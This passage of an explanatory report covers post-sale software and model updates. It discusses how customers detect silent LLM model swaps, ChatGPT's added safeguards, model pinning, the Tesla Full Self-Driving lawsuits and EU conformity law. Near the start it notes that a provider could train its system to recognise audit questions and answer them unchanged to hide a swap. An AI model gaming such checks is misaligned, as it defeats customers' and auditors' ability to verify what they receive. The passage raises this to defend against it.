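| Comparing full answers (Model Equality Testing) | $146 | 0.67 |
| Tracking reported probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Undecided prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |

At these prices a customer can afford to watch for changes, but a positive result doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse, and it doesn't prove that the provider was dishonest. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that altered settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same. *CertClaim* (2026) similarly criticizes the tests that compare answers, because they can wrongly indicate a swapped model when an honest provider changes its setup.

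*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to be less sensitive to such settings, mainly for checking companies that resell access to other firms' models. The test uses questions about obscure facts that the genuine model answers the same way every time, even if wrongly. Another model is unlikely to repeat its mistakes. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense for a reseller, with no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. It also flagged 7 of 28 services on real resale platforms.

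OpenAI used to offer a more direct check by attaching to each answer a code that was supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, sending the same request each time. Even the most stable of the four dated snapshots they tested returned 37 different codes in two months, and another returned 163.

They rightly conclude that the code cannot show whether today's system is the one someone tested last month. But OpenAI has never explained exactly what the code covers, and the code might change just because a request goes to a different group of servers. The probability test found no change in OpenAI's models in 2025, one of which was also in the 2026 survey. So the constantly changing codes are weak evidence that the models' answers were changing. OpenAI has since marked the code as obsolete and left it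 out of its newer API.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could also learn to recognise the test questions and answer those as before. Stronger proof would have to come from the provider's own machines. A protected area of a chip can sign each answer together with a record of the exact software and weights that produced it, so any change would alter the record. Cryptographic proofs can do something similar, but *From Models to Services* reports that one such method takes up to 15 minutes per proof, for a model much smaller than the leading ones. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, which customers have little power to demand.

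### Safeguards that arrived after release

Providers also use in-place updates to add protections that a product lacked when it went on sale. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI promised parental controls for ChatGPT within a month. A week earlier, the company had been sued by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot.

OpenAI released the controls on schedule, on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory and voice, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. By then ChatGPT had been public for 34 months, and OpenAI had allowed children to use it from the age of 13. Unlike the owners of Tesla's HW3 cars, these families did not need new hardware and were waiting only for OpenAI to build the controls.

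Age prediction took longer. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to estimate whether a user was under 18, and began introducing it in January 2026. The system uses signals such as a user's stated age and the times of day they are active. It applies stricter settings to accounts it classifies as belonging to minors, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age.

There is little public evidence of what either safeguard has achieved. The parental controls work only if a parent knows about them and the teenager agrees to link accounts. In October 2025 a Washington Post columnist got round them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Age prediction is meant to close that gap, but it mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose 10% of 100 million users are minors, and the system recognises 90% of them but misjudges 5% of adults.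 It would miss a million minors and restrict 4.5 million adults, who would make up a third of all restricted accounts. To judge the benefit, researchers would also need to know how often harmful conversations happened before and after the safeguards were introduced, and only OpenAI has that data.

In September 2025, another safeguard in ChatGPT began sending sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model, which OpenAI considered better at handling them, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Some paying customers objected that they were not getting the model they had chosen. But the model someone likes best may serve them badly when they are in distress, particularly if they like it because it agrees with them.

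### The case for and against pinning

Developers can avoid many in-place updates by pinning, which means always requesting the same snapshot. A company might test a model on 3,000 insurance letters, correct its prompts until the error rate is acceptable, and then want the model to stay the same. Researchers need a stable version so that others can repeat their experiments. Ristea and Mavroudis add the case of an auditor who certifies a model before release. If the model can change without notice, nobody can tell whether the certificate still applies to the version the public is using.

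Customers who pin a snapshot also keep any faults it has, such as dangerous medical advice or vulnerability to a known trick, until they switch to another. The people at risk are often the customers' own users, who don't know which snapshot they are using. If OpenAI had offered the flattering GPT-4o as a snapshot with a long guarantee of availability, some apps could have kept using it long after ChatGPT dropped it.

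The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to ship security updates separately from functionality updates where technically feasible. This is hard with a neural network if the repair requires training. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia articles also changed detectably. A provider that retrains a model to refuse one dangerous request may therefore also change how it writes insurance letters. Filters outside the model are easier to update separately and offer the best chance of quickly protecting users of a pinned snapshot, but they can still block legitimate requests that used to work.

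Pinning a model to a snapshot also protects customers less than they may assume. It fixes the model's weights but not the systems that run them, where the routing and compiler faults of 2025 arose. It also works only as long as the provider keeps the snapshot running. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so a customer who has pinned one for two years may have only 60 days to adapt to two years of changes.

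People who use apps get even less protection. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying users within days after an outcry. Many users missed its warmth, a trait close to the sycophancy OpenAI had been trying to reduce. When the company withdrew the model in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people. EU consumer law limits how much a trader may change a digital service during a contract, but it does not entitle anyone to keep a particular model.

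The case for pinning a model version is strongest when a customer has tested the model for a specific task and checks its results. It is much weaker for a general chatbot that gives personal advice to people who don't test it. A provider can reduce the conflict between keeping a model stable and fixing it by announcing each change, running the old and new versions side by side for a period, and shortening that period when the old version is dangerous. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Customers would still have to pay for their own retesting, even when the update fixes the provider's own fault.

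## Holding a seller to a promised feature

Thomas LoSavio, a Californian, paid Tesla $8,000 for self-driving packages in early 2017 and sued in 2022, when his car still could not drive itself. By December 2026 no court had decided whether Tesla misled him. The judges had spent four years considering which buyers could sue, whether they had sued in time, and whether they could sue together.

### Facts, sales talk and forecasts

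A disappointed buyer in the United States can argue that the seller broke a warranty, a promise that forms part of the sale. Santa Barbara Superior Court (2026) quotes California's version of the rule, under which any "affirmation of fact or promise" about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "guarantee" or intend to give a warranty. The wording covers promises about the future as well as statements about the present. But order forms often state that they contain the whole agreement, and they tend to promise less than the seller's website or its chief executive.

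Buyers usually add claims for false advertising and fraud because these depend less on the wording of the contract. These claims require a misleading statement of fact that would matter to a reasonable customer. Courts disregard puffery, which is sales talk too vague to check. A claim that a car will "keep getting better" is probably puffery.

Forecasts are harder to classify because a prediction that fails was not necessarily false when the seller made it. The buyer generally has to show that the seller did not believe the prediction or had no reasonable basis for it, and the seller holds most of that evidence. A false statement about the present is easier to challenge because the buyer can compare it with the product.

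LoSavio relied on one statement about the car as sold and one about a future goal. Tesla's website stated that all its cars "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". Musk told a press conference in October 2016 that he felt "pretty good" about demonstrating a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch". That goal concerned a demonstration by Tesla rather than a customer's car.

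The two kinds of statement can also overlap. In May 2017, when someone asked Musk about the cross-country drive, he replied that it was "just software limited" and that any car with the 2016 hardware could do it. The date of the drive was a forecast, but "just software limited" was a claim about the hardware already in the car. That claim depended on a guess about software that nobody had written. Having guessed does not necessarily help Tesla, because California's law of negligent misrepresentation covers people who assert something as fact without reasonable grounds for believing it.

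In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed LoSavio to pursue claims based on both statements (Claims Journal, 2024). Quartz quotes her summary of the allegation that Musk promised self-driving cars for the next year, and then for "every 'next' year", in increasingly specific terms. A company that has missed the same forecast several years in a row has good reason to doubt it when making it again.

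Tesla's shareholders did worse with a similar complaint. In September 2024 another judge in the same court dismissed their suit over Musk's statements about driver assistance. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found most of the statements too general, not false when made, or within a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in December 2025. The safe harbour is part of securities law and does not protect a company against claims by its customers.

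### Arbitration for most buyers

In September 2023 Judge Haywood Gilliam, who had the case before Lin, sent four other owners who sued alongside LoSavio to arbitration before they could argue in court about what Tesla's statements meant. They had ordered their cars online, and the order agreement required a private arbitrator to decide disputes instead of a judge or jury.

The clause set out in the order, *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (Gilliam, 2023), covers any dispute with Tesla, including claims about statements Tesla made before the sale, and bars customers from joining their claims together. The owners objected that Tesla had put the clause in small print behind a link. Gilliam disagreed because the link appeared in blue just above the "Place Order" button, the agreement was only a few pages long, and the clause had its own box. Customers could also opt out by posting a letter to Tesla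 within 30 days.

Hardly anyone opted out of arbitration. Tesla's data showed at least 212 customers in the California case who had bought or subscribed to FSD between June 2017 and July 2024 and had opted out. A new owner has little reason to prepare for a lawsuit about software due in a year or two, and the 30-day opt-out period ends long before anyone can know that the promise has failed.

Under the arbitration clause, Tesla pays all the arbitration fees, and the hearing takes place in the customer's own city or county. Some owners have won. In 2025 an arbitrator ordered Tesla to refund the $10,000 that Marc Dobin, a lawyer, had paid for FSD in 2021. But an award like this does not bind later arbitrators, and most owners don't have Dobin's legal training.

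Arbitration can become expensive for the company if enough customers use it. Andrew Kirtley, who represented some of the owners, told Carrier Management (2023) that he was prepared to file thousands of individual cases. If each cost Tesla $3,000 in fees, 5,000 cases would cost it $15 million before any refunds. Lawyers would still have to find the customers and prepare each claim separately.

The clause also lets customers use small-claims courts, which are cheap and do not require a lawyer. The owner whose car had only the older HW2.5 computer won his judgment in one of these courts, and Tesla had to pay for an HW3. His claim suited small-claims court because he needed a specific part with a known price. A claim for a refund of the whole FSD package may exceed the court's limit, which in California is $12,500 for an individual, since FSD has cost up to $15,000. A small-claims judgment also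 sets no precedent, so each owner has to prove their own case.

### How waiting for an update can use up the time to sue

Arbitration did not apply to LoSavio, but Gilliam dismissed his claims too, because he had sued too late. The time limits ranged from two to four years, and LoSavio had bought the car more than five years before he sued. Gilliam reasoned that each time LoSavio drove, he could presumably see what the system could not do.

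This reasoning works for an ordinary defect but poorly for a promised update. The missing function is visible from the first day, but the seller has told the customer to expect that. A buyer who believes the seller can therefore lose the right to sue by waiting. There is some justification for a firm deadline, because witnesses forget and companies need to know when their liability ends, but it rewards a seller for keeping customers hopeful.

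Gilliam let LoSavio amend his complaint, and Lin, who took over the case, accepted the new version in May 2024. In it, LoSavio argued that Tesla's repeated assurances had kept him from discovering the problem, or from suing over it, until April 2022. Tesla's website may support this argument, because it stated that self-driving depended on "extensive software validation and regulatory approval", which could have led owners to blame regulators for the delay. LoSavio produced evidence that Tesla had never asked California for permission to deploy a system at Level 3 or above.

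Lin dismissed all the warranty claims in the same ruling, which Daily Journal covered in *Tesla must face lawsuit over self-driving technology, judge rules* (2024). Warranty law is generally a poor fit for promised software. The implied warranty that comes with most goods requires them to be fit for their ordinary purpose, and a Tesla that cannot drive itself is still a working car. Under the commercial code that nearly every US state has adopted, a warranty claim normally expires four years after delivery, even if the buyer did not know about the breach. The main exception is a warranty that explicitly covers future performance.

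### Suing as a group

LoSavio's remaining claim was for a few thousand dollars against a very large company. Few lawyers would take that to trial for one customer, so he asked to represent other buyers in a class action. To certify a class, a federal judge must find that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them.

On 18 August 2025 Lin certified two classes of Californian FSD customers who could seek money. According to the order, reproduced in FindLaw's *In re*, one class had at least 3,595 people who bought before Tesla introduced its arbitration clause in May 2017, and the other had at least 212 who later opted out of the clause. A third class, drawn from the same people, could ask the court to stop Tesla from repeating the hardware statement.

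The sums at stake were modest. The plaintiffs wanted full refunds, arguing that Tesla had delivered no safe and reliable self-driving features and therefore nothing of value. At prices between $3,000 and $15,000, refunds for 3,807 people would total $11 million to $57 million, probably towards the lower end because most of the class bought early. A jury might well award less, since many customers have used FSD for years as driver assistance and presumably got some value from it.

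Lin separated the two statements at this stage by how many buyers had seen each one, not by whether each was a fact or a forecast. False-advertising claims need no proof that every buyer relied on a statement if the company exposed practically all of them to it, as with a label on a box or a huge advertising campaign. Tesla pointed out that it had used neither (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

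The cross-country statement failed this test. Musk had made it four times, once at the press conference and three times on Twitter. He had a huge following, but the 2017 post drew only about 300 reactions and the 2019 post about 2,000. There was no evidence that the statement had ever appeared on Tesla's website.

The hardware statement was on the website's Autopilot page from October 2016 to August 2024, and at times on the pages for the Model S and Model X. Tesla sells directly to customers rather than through independent dealers, so the Autopilot page was usually the only detailed written account of FSD that customers got from the company. Lin inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the package would have read that page.

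Tesla replied that more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin answered, correctly, that most visitors to a carmaker's website are not about to buy FSD, so the 11 million did not matter. The 14,000 is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Tesla delivered about 112,000 cars worldwide in the last quarter of 2019, or some 37,000 a month, so the page apparently had fewer visitors than Tesla had customers. Not all of those customers bought FSD, and the count missed people who used ad blockers, but a good number of buyers may still never have opened the page.

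On 16 October 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit reversed the certification. They held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the plaintiffs had no proof that all class members saw the statement on the website. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had urged this approach in a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that a class should contain only people who were actually harmed and that proof of exposure has to come first (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Losavio v. Tesla Inc. Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

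| | Hardware statement | Cross-country statement |
|---|---|---|
| What it claimed | The car already has the hardware for self-driving | Tesla will demonstrate a coast-to-coast drive by a stated time |
| Ruling on dismissal, May 2024 | Claims may proceed | Claims may proceed |
| Lin on exposure, August 2025 | Almost all FSD buyers probably saw it | Too few buyers shown to have seen it |
| Ninth Circuit, October 2026 | No proof that all class members saw it | Not part of the certified claims |

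The Chamber's principle is sound, since a buyer who never saw the statement was not misled by it. But applied strictly, it favors a company that spreads a promise over web pages, press conferences and social media instead of printing it on a box. Apple, which advertised its delayed Siri features widely, resolved the claims of all eligible buyers in a single settlement. Tesla gave its customers a similar message for much longer but could argue that each had heard it in a different way.

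The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the hardware statement was false. LoSavio can continue alone, and other buyers not bound by the arbitration clause can bring their own suits if the deadline to sue has not passed. Later in October, the owners asked the full court to rehear the case, and Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that they want the court to clarify the standard for certifying deceptive-advertising classes. The court had apparently not ruled on the request by early December.

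### Waller v. Tesla

David Waller of Kentucky sued Tesla on 4 June 2026, six weeks after Elon Musk admitted that the company's Hardware 3 (HW3) computer cannot support unsupervised driving. Waller had paid $7,000 for "Full Self-Driving Capability" with a new Model S in June 2020 and opted out of arbitration a week later. According to Electrek, his lawyers want to represent customers who also opted out, in 27 states that do not include California. The claims include breach of express warranty, fraud and unjust enrichment.

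Waller's complaint starts the time limit at the admission on 22 April 2026, arguing that owners could not have known earlier that their hardware was inadequate. Tesla can argue for several earlier dates. In January 2025 Musk told investors that "we're going to have to upgrade people's hardware 3 computer" for those who had bought FSD. Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by Waller's own lawyers, quotes this remark. Tesla can also point to LoSavio, who sued over the same hardware statement in September 2022, and will argue that Waller could have known by then too.

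The start date determines whether some claims are too late, but doesn't affect others. A three-year limit, for example, would have expired in September 2025 if it started in September 2022, but would run until January 2028 if it started in January 2025. The warranty claim looks weakest, because the usual four years from delivery ended in 2024. To overcome that limit, Waller would probably have to persuade the court that Tesla had explicitly promised how the car would perform in the future.

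He has unusually good evidence of what he saw, since the complaint lists Tesla's order page and about a dozen news articles that he read before buying. But this may make a class action harder, because few other customers will have read the same articles. The order page might overcome the Ninth Circuit's objection. A customer could buy FSD without opening the Autopilot page, but would almost certainly see the words "Full Self-Driving Capability" when ordering. The plaintiffs would then have to show that the name itself was a false statement of fact.

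The class also includes owners of cars with Tesla's first driver-assistance hardware, which the company fitted from 2014. They will find it harder to rely on the October 2016 statement, because it described the second-generation hardware.

### California's case against the names

In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge heard the case in 2025 and agreed. In December 2025 the department adopted the judge's finding but held off on the proposed 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to give the company time to change its marketing.

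Tesla had already renamed its main product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and that it would not suspend Tesla's licences. Tesla nevertheless went to court to overturn the finding of false advertising. According to an October 2026 Claims Journal headline, Tesla dropped the "self-driving" branding in Europe to satisfy regulators.

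The department did not have to prove that any particular customer had seen the names, relied on them or lost money, which let it succeed where the class action has so far failed. But owners got no refunds from the case, which mainly protects future customers, who now see the word "Supervised" before they pay. Electrek reports that Tesla also added the word to FSD contracts that existing owners had already signed, but that does not change what those owners were told when they bought.

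### Owners' actions in Australia and China

Thousands of Australian owners are suing Tesla in a class action that the law firm JGA Saddler filed in the Federal Court in February 2025. They allege that the cars brake suddenly without explanation, that their range was overstated, and that their hardware cannot deliver self-driving.

Two features of Australian law make their position stronger than LoSavio's. First, a claim can start as a class action without a judge certifying the class, although the court can later stop it from continuing as one if individual suits would be more suitable. Second, the Australian Consumer Law treats a statement about the future as misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for it. The company has to produce some evidence of those grounds, or the law presumes it had none. In the United States, the customer usually has to obtain this evidence from the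 company. A company that based its forecast on test results and engineering estimates can produce them, so the Australian rule does not punish honest forecasts.

Chinese owners have brought claims over FSD too. China's consumer-protection law entitles a customer who proves fraud to a refund plus three times the price. FSD cost 64,000 yuan in China, so a successful claim for the package alone would bring 256,000 yuan, or about $36,000. Tesla has lost under this rule before, when a Beijing court found that it had sold a used Model S without revealing the extent of earlier repairs. Fraud is harder to prove with FSD. A seller who hides a repair knows about it, but Tesla can argue that it honestly expected HW3 to be good enough, unless owners can show that it knew of the chip's bandwidth shortfall when it sold them the package.

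### What EU law counts as part of the product

Dutch owners of HW3 cars have also organised a collective claim. They can use European rules that suit promised software better than US warranty law does. Directive 2019/771, on the sale of goods, requires sellers to supply goods that conform to the contract and meet the customer's fair expectations. It has applied to sales since 1 January 2022 and expressly covers goods that need software to work, such as phones and cars.

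Under Article 7, those expectations take account of public statements by the seller or the manufacturer, particularly in advertising. The customer does not have to show that the statement appears in the contract. The seller is bound by it unless the seller shows that it could not reasonably have known of the statement, that the statement had been corrected before the sale, or that the statement could not have influenced the decision to buy. The burden of proof is therefore on the seller, whereas LoSavio had to show that thousands of people had seen the statement in his case.

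The same article requires the seller to supply the updates needed to keep the goods in conformity, including security updates, for as long as the customer can reasonably expect. Under the directive's recitals, the seller does not have to supply upgraded versions or extend the product's functions beyond what conformity requires, unless the contract provides otherwise.

A promised upgrade can still be covered, depending on how the seller made the promise:

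| What the seller did | Does the EU duty cover it? |
|---|---|
| Wrote the future function into the contract | Yes. Article 6 requires updates "as stipulated by the sales contract" |
| Advertised that the hardware was already sufficient | Very probably. This is a public statement about the goods at delivery |
| Advertised a function for a later date | Arguable. The customer can claim a reasonable expectation, and the seller can cite the recitals |
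| Said only that the product would improve | Probably not, because the expectation is too vague |
| Promised nothing | No, apart from updates that keep the product working and secure |

The third row matters most for products like the iPhone 16, and the directive's text does not settle it. The better reading favours the customer. The recitals limit upgrades to what conformity requires, and conformity depends partly on advertising. If a company sells a phone by showing what its assistant will soon do, a reasonable customer expects the assistant to do it. A seller can avoid being held to that expectation by telling the customer specifically that the function is missing and getting separate, express agreement to that before the sale, but a footnote in the advertisement is not enough.

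If the goods do not conform, the customer can ask for repair or replacement free of charge and within a reasonable time. For an HW3 car, repair would mean a retrofit. The seller can refuse if repair and replacement are both impossible or disproportionately expensive. The customer can then claim a price reduction or, unless the defect is minor, return the goods for a refund. These remedies do not include a discount on the customer's next car.

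Time limits are a problem in Europe too. The directive makes the seller liable for defects that become apparent within two years of delivery. If the defect in HW3 cars became apparent only with Musk's admission in April 2026, the two years had already passed for nearly all such cars in Europe.

Member states may set longer periods, however, and the Netherlands has no fixed one. Under Dutch law, the period depends on how long a product of that kind should last, which for a car is much more than two years. The customer must complain promptly after discovering the defect, and a complaint within two months always counts as prompt. An owner who learned of the problem from Musk's admission could therefore safely complain until 22 June 2026. This makes the Netherlands one of the better places in Europe to bring such a claim, although many HW3 cars predate the directive and fall under older rules,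 which also took account of a manufacturer's advertising.

### Changes to a digital service

A subscription to a chatbot or a streaming service falls under a companion law, Directive 2019/770 on digital content and services, which has similar rules on conformity and advertising. Under Article 19, the provider may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service in conformity only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the customer pays nothing extra, and the provider explains them clearly.

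If a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider must give reasonable notice, and the customer has 30 days to leave without charge. The provider can avoid this by letting the customer keep the old version at no extra cost, as long as that version still conforms.

The right to leave adds little for a customer who pays $20 a month for an AI model, since they can usually cancel anyway. It matters more to a customer who has paid in advance. If, three months into a $240 annual plan, the provider withdraws the features that made it worth the price, the customer can leave and recover about $180 for the remaining nine months. But the customer has to notice the change first, and providers often had not announced the in-place updates that caused the most trouble in 2025 and 2026, or did not know they had gone wrong. The rules also protect only consumers, so a company that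 builds its product on an AI model has to rely on its contract.

Article 19 does not normally apply to software that comes with a phone or a car. That software falls under the sale-of-goods directive, which has no equivalent article, so an owner whose car gets worse after an update has to argue that the car no longer conforms. An FSD subscription taken out separately, months after buying the car, probably counts as a digital service and so falls under Article 19. Two owners of identical cars could therefore have different rights over the same update, depending on whether they bought FSD with the car or subscribed later.

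### How long updates must continue

None of these rules specifies how many years updates must last. "As long as the customer can reasonably expect" is a flexible standard, but it gives a customer in a shop little idea of how long a product will be updated. Newer EU laws set minimum periods.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix security weaknesses for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must also tell customers, at the time of purchase, the month and year support will end. These duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. The act excludes cars, which have their own security rules, and does not require anyone to deliver a promised feature.

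Since 20 June 2025, a separate ecodesign regulation has required makers of phones and tablets to keep operating-system updates available free of charge for five years after they stop placing a model on the market. If a company sells the last batch of a phone to shops in June 2027, the period runs until June 2032. Counting from the end of sales protects people who buy late, often at a discount. Under many older policies, they got a year or two less support than the first customers. However, the duty applies to makers "if they provide" such updates, so a company could argue that it need not produce any.

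The United States has no general minimum period for software updates. In November 2024 staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, published a survey of 184 internet-connected products, including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. For nearly 89% of them, the manufacturer's product page did not state how long updates would continue. The staff warned that this omission could break the law on written warranties if the product came with one and cost more than $15. They also warned that it could be deceptive to advertise how long a product would work and then stop updating it sooner. The staff did not check how long companies actually provided updates, so some manufacturers that gave no date may have supported their products for years. But their customers could not know that when they paid, and had no stated date to hold the company to afterwards.

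## Who is liable when an update, or its absence, injures someone

Contract and advertising law mainly help buyers. A pedestrian hit by a car after a faulty update has to rely on other rules, above all product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause. Courts have traditionally judged a product as it was when it left the maker, which works badly when the maker can still change it afterward.

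### Judging a product by its first day

Florida has put the traditional rule into a statute, which requires juries to consider the state of the art "at the time of manufacture, not at the time of loss or injury", as quoted in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber defends the rule with the history of seat belts. The three-point belt dates from 1959, and by 1968 all new American cars had to have seat belts. Without the rule, a jury in 1970 might have called a 1960 car defective for lacking a feature that few makers offered in 1960.

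Judging a product as of the day it left the factory is fair to a company that can't reach it again. But suppose a car leaves the factory in 2026 with sound braking software, and an update in 2028 makes it brake too late. The car had no defect when it was new. Or suppose the maker discovers a dangerous fault in 2028 that nobody could have detected in 2026, and has a repair ready but doesn't send it. By the standards of 2026, that car isn't defective either.

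Someone hurt by a bad update can sue the maker for negligence, because releasing the update was a new act, but must prove that the maker was careless. Strict product liability doesn't require that proof. To use it, the injured person could argue that the update was itself a defective product, but US courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a design-defect claim against the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, at least for faults in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

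### What a US maker owes after the sale

If the maker sends no update at all, the injured person can try to show that it should have warned its customers. The usual starting point is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow, though it does not bind them. Under section 10, a seller must give a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which requires four things:

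- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The conditions that a seller be able to find and reach its customers used to protect many sellers. A company that sold power saws through hardware shops in 1990 doesn't know who owns them now. A carmaker that sends over-the-air updates knows where to send a message and can display it on the dashboard at almost no cost. Most disputes will therefore be about what the company knew, and the driving data it collects makes it harder to claim that it didn't know.

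A warning may not help the pedestrian, however, unless the driver acts on it. US courts generally don't require a maker to improve a product it has already sold. Under section 11 of the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller has begun one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to create a wider duty in 1995, in a case about a metalworking press. The main reason for this limit is that improving a product would become extremely expensive if the maker had to rebuild all the older models each time it released a safer one.

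Over-the-air updates weaken this argument but don't defeat it. Sending software costs little, but adapting and testing it for old hardware can cost a lot, as Tesla's work on a smaller FSD for HW3 cars suggests. A general duty to improve products might also encourage companies to build ones they can't update. A narrower duty to send any finished safety repair that runs on the older hardware would be easier to justify.

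People injured before a company sends out a repair often can't use that repair as evidence. To avoid discouraging repairs, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars them from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If a maker releases a braking repair on 1 June, someone hurt on 30 May can't use it to prove a defect, but someone hurt on 2 June by a car that hasn't received it can, because the rule covers only measures taken after the injury. If the maker denies that a safer design was feasible, the person hurt in May can still use the repair to show that it was. California's state courts don't apply their version of the rule to strict liability claims.

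### The crash in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

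The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out many undisputed facts, some of which favour Tesla. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He knew that stopping at junctions was his job, and admitted that he could have seen this one from at least 1,000 feet away.

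Other facts favour the victims. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. It also let drivers turn on Autosteer on rural roads like this one, although its manual warned them to use it only on highways and limited-access roads.

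The car's software had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee or brake. Tesla (2025) explained in a post-trial motion that the software detected these hazards only in shadow mode, which could not brake or steer the car. The company was therefore using the car to help develop a safety function that could not yet protect people in the car's path. Tesla had a reason to keep the function off, since a car that reacts to every object beside the road may brake unnecessarily and cause a crash behind it.

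Both sides also agreed that McGee's Autopilot package lacked the hardware for future self-driving software. That is hard to reconcile with Tesla's website, which said at the time that all its cars had this hardware.

### The verdict and the appeal

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the victims' claims of negligent misrepresentation and defective manufacture, according to the *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The jury had to decide whether Autopilot was badly designed and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. The victims argued that the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane.

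In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's share of this $129 million is $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Florida law does not make Tesla pay McGee's share of about $86 million, which is far more than most drivers could afford. McGee had settled with the victims separately, and they will bear any part of his share that the settlement didn't cover.

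Bloom's refusal to overturn the verdict became public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Electrek reports that Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

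Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. The argument is strong on braking, since carmakers then designed automatic brakes to react to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, but weaker on restricting and monitoring the driver. Tesla notes that only one model, a Cadillac, restricted where drivers could use a system like Autosteer, and only four watched the driver with a camera. But Tesla had judged roads like the one where McGee crashed unsuitable for Autosteer, and it had a record of his lockouts.

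Punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected them in another fatal Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner, because Tesla had met industry standards and warned drivers. The court also said Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that did not exist and that it had not advertised. It did not decide whether a company can be liable when it advertises safety technology that doesn't exist yet.

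Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation, and the two sides disagree about whether to triple all the compensation or only Tesla's share. The Chamber cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the defendant's share, and argues that the US Constitution may require an even lower limit.

| What the appeals court might decide | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
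|---|---|---|
| Cap based on the full $129 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap based on Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| No more than Tesla's share, on constitutional grounds | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |

The court could also order a new trial or clear Tesla altogether.

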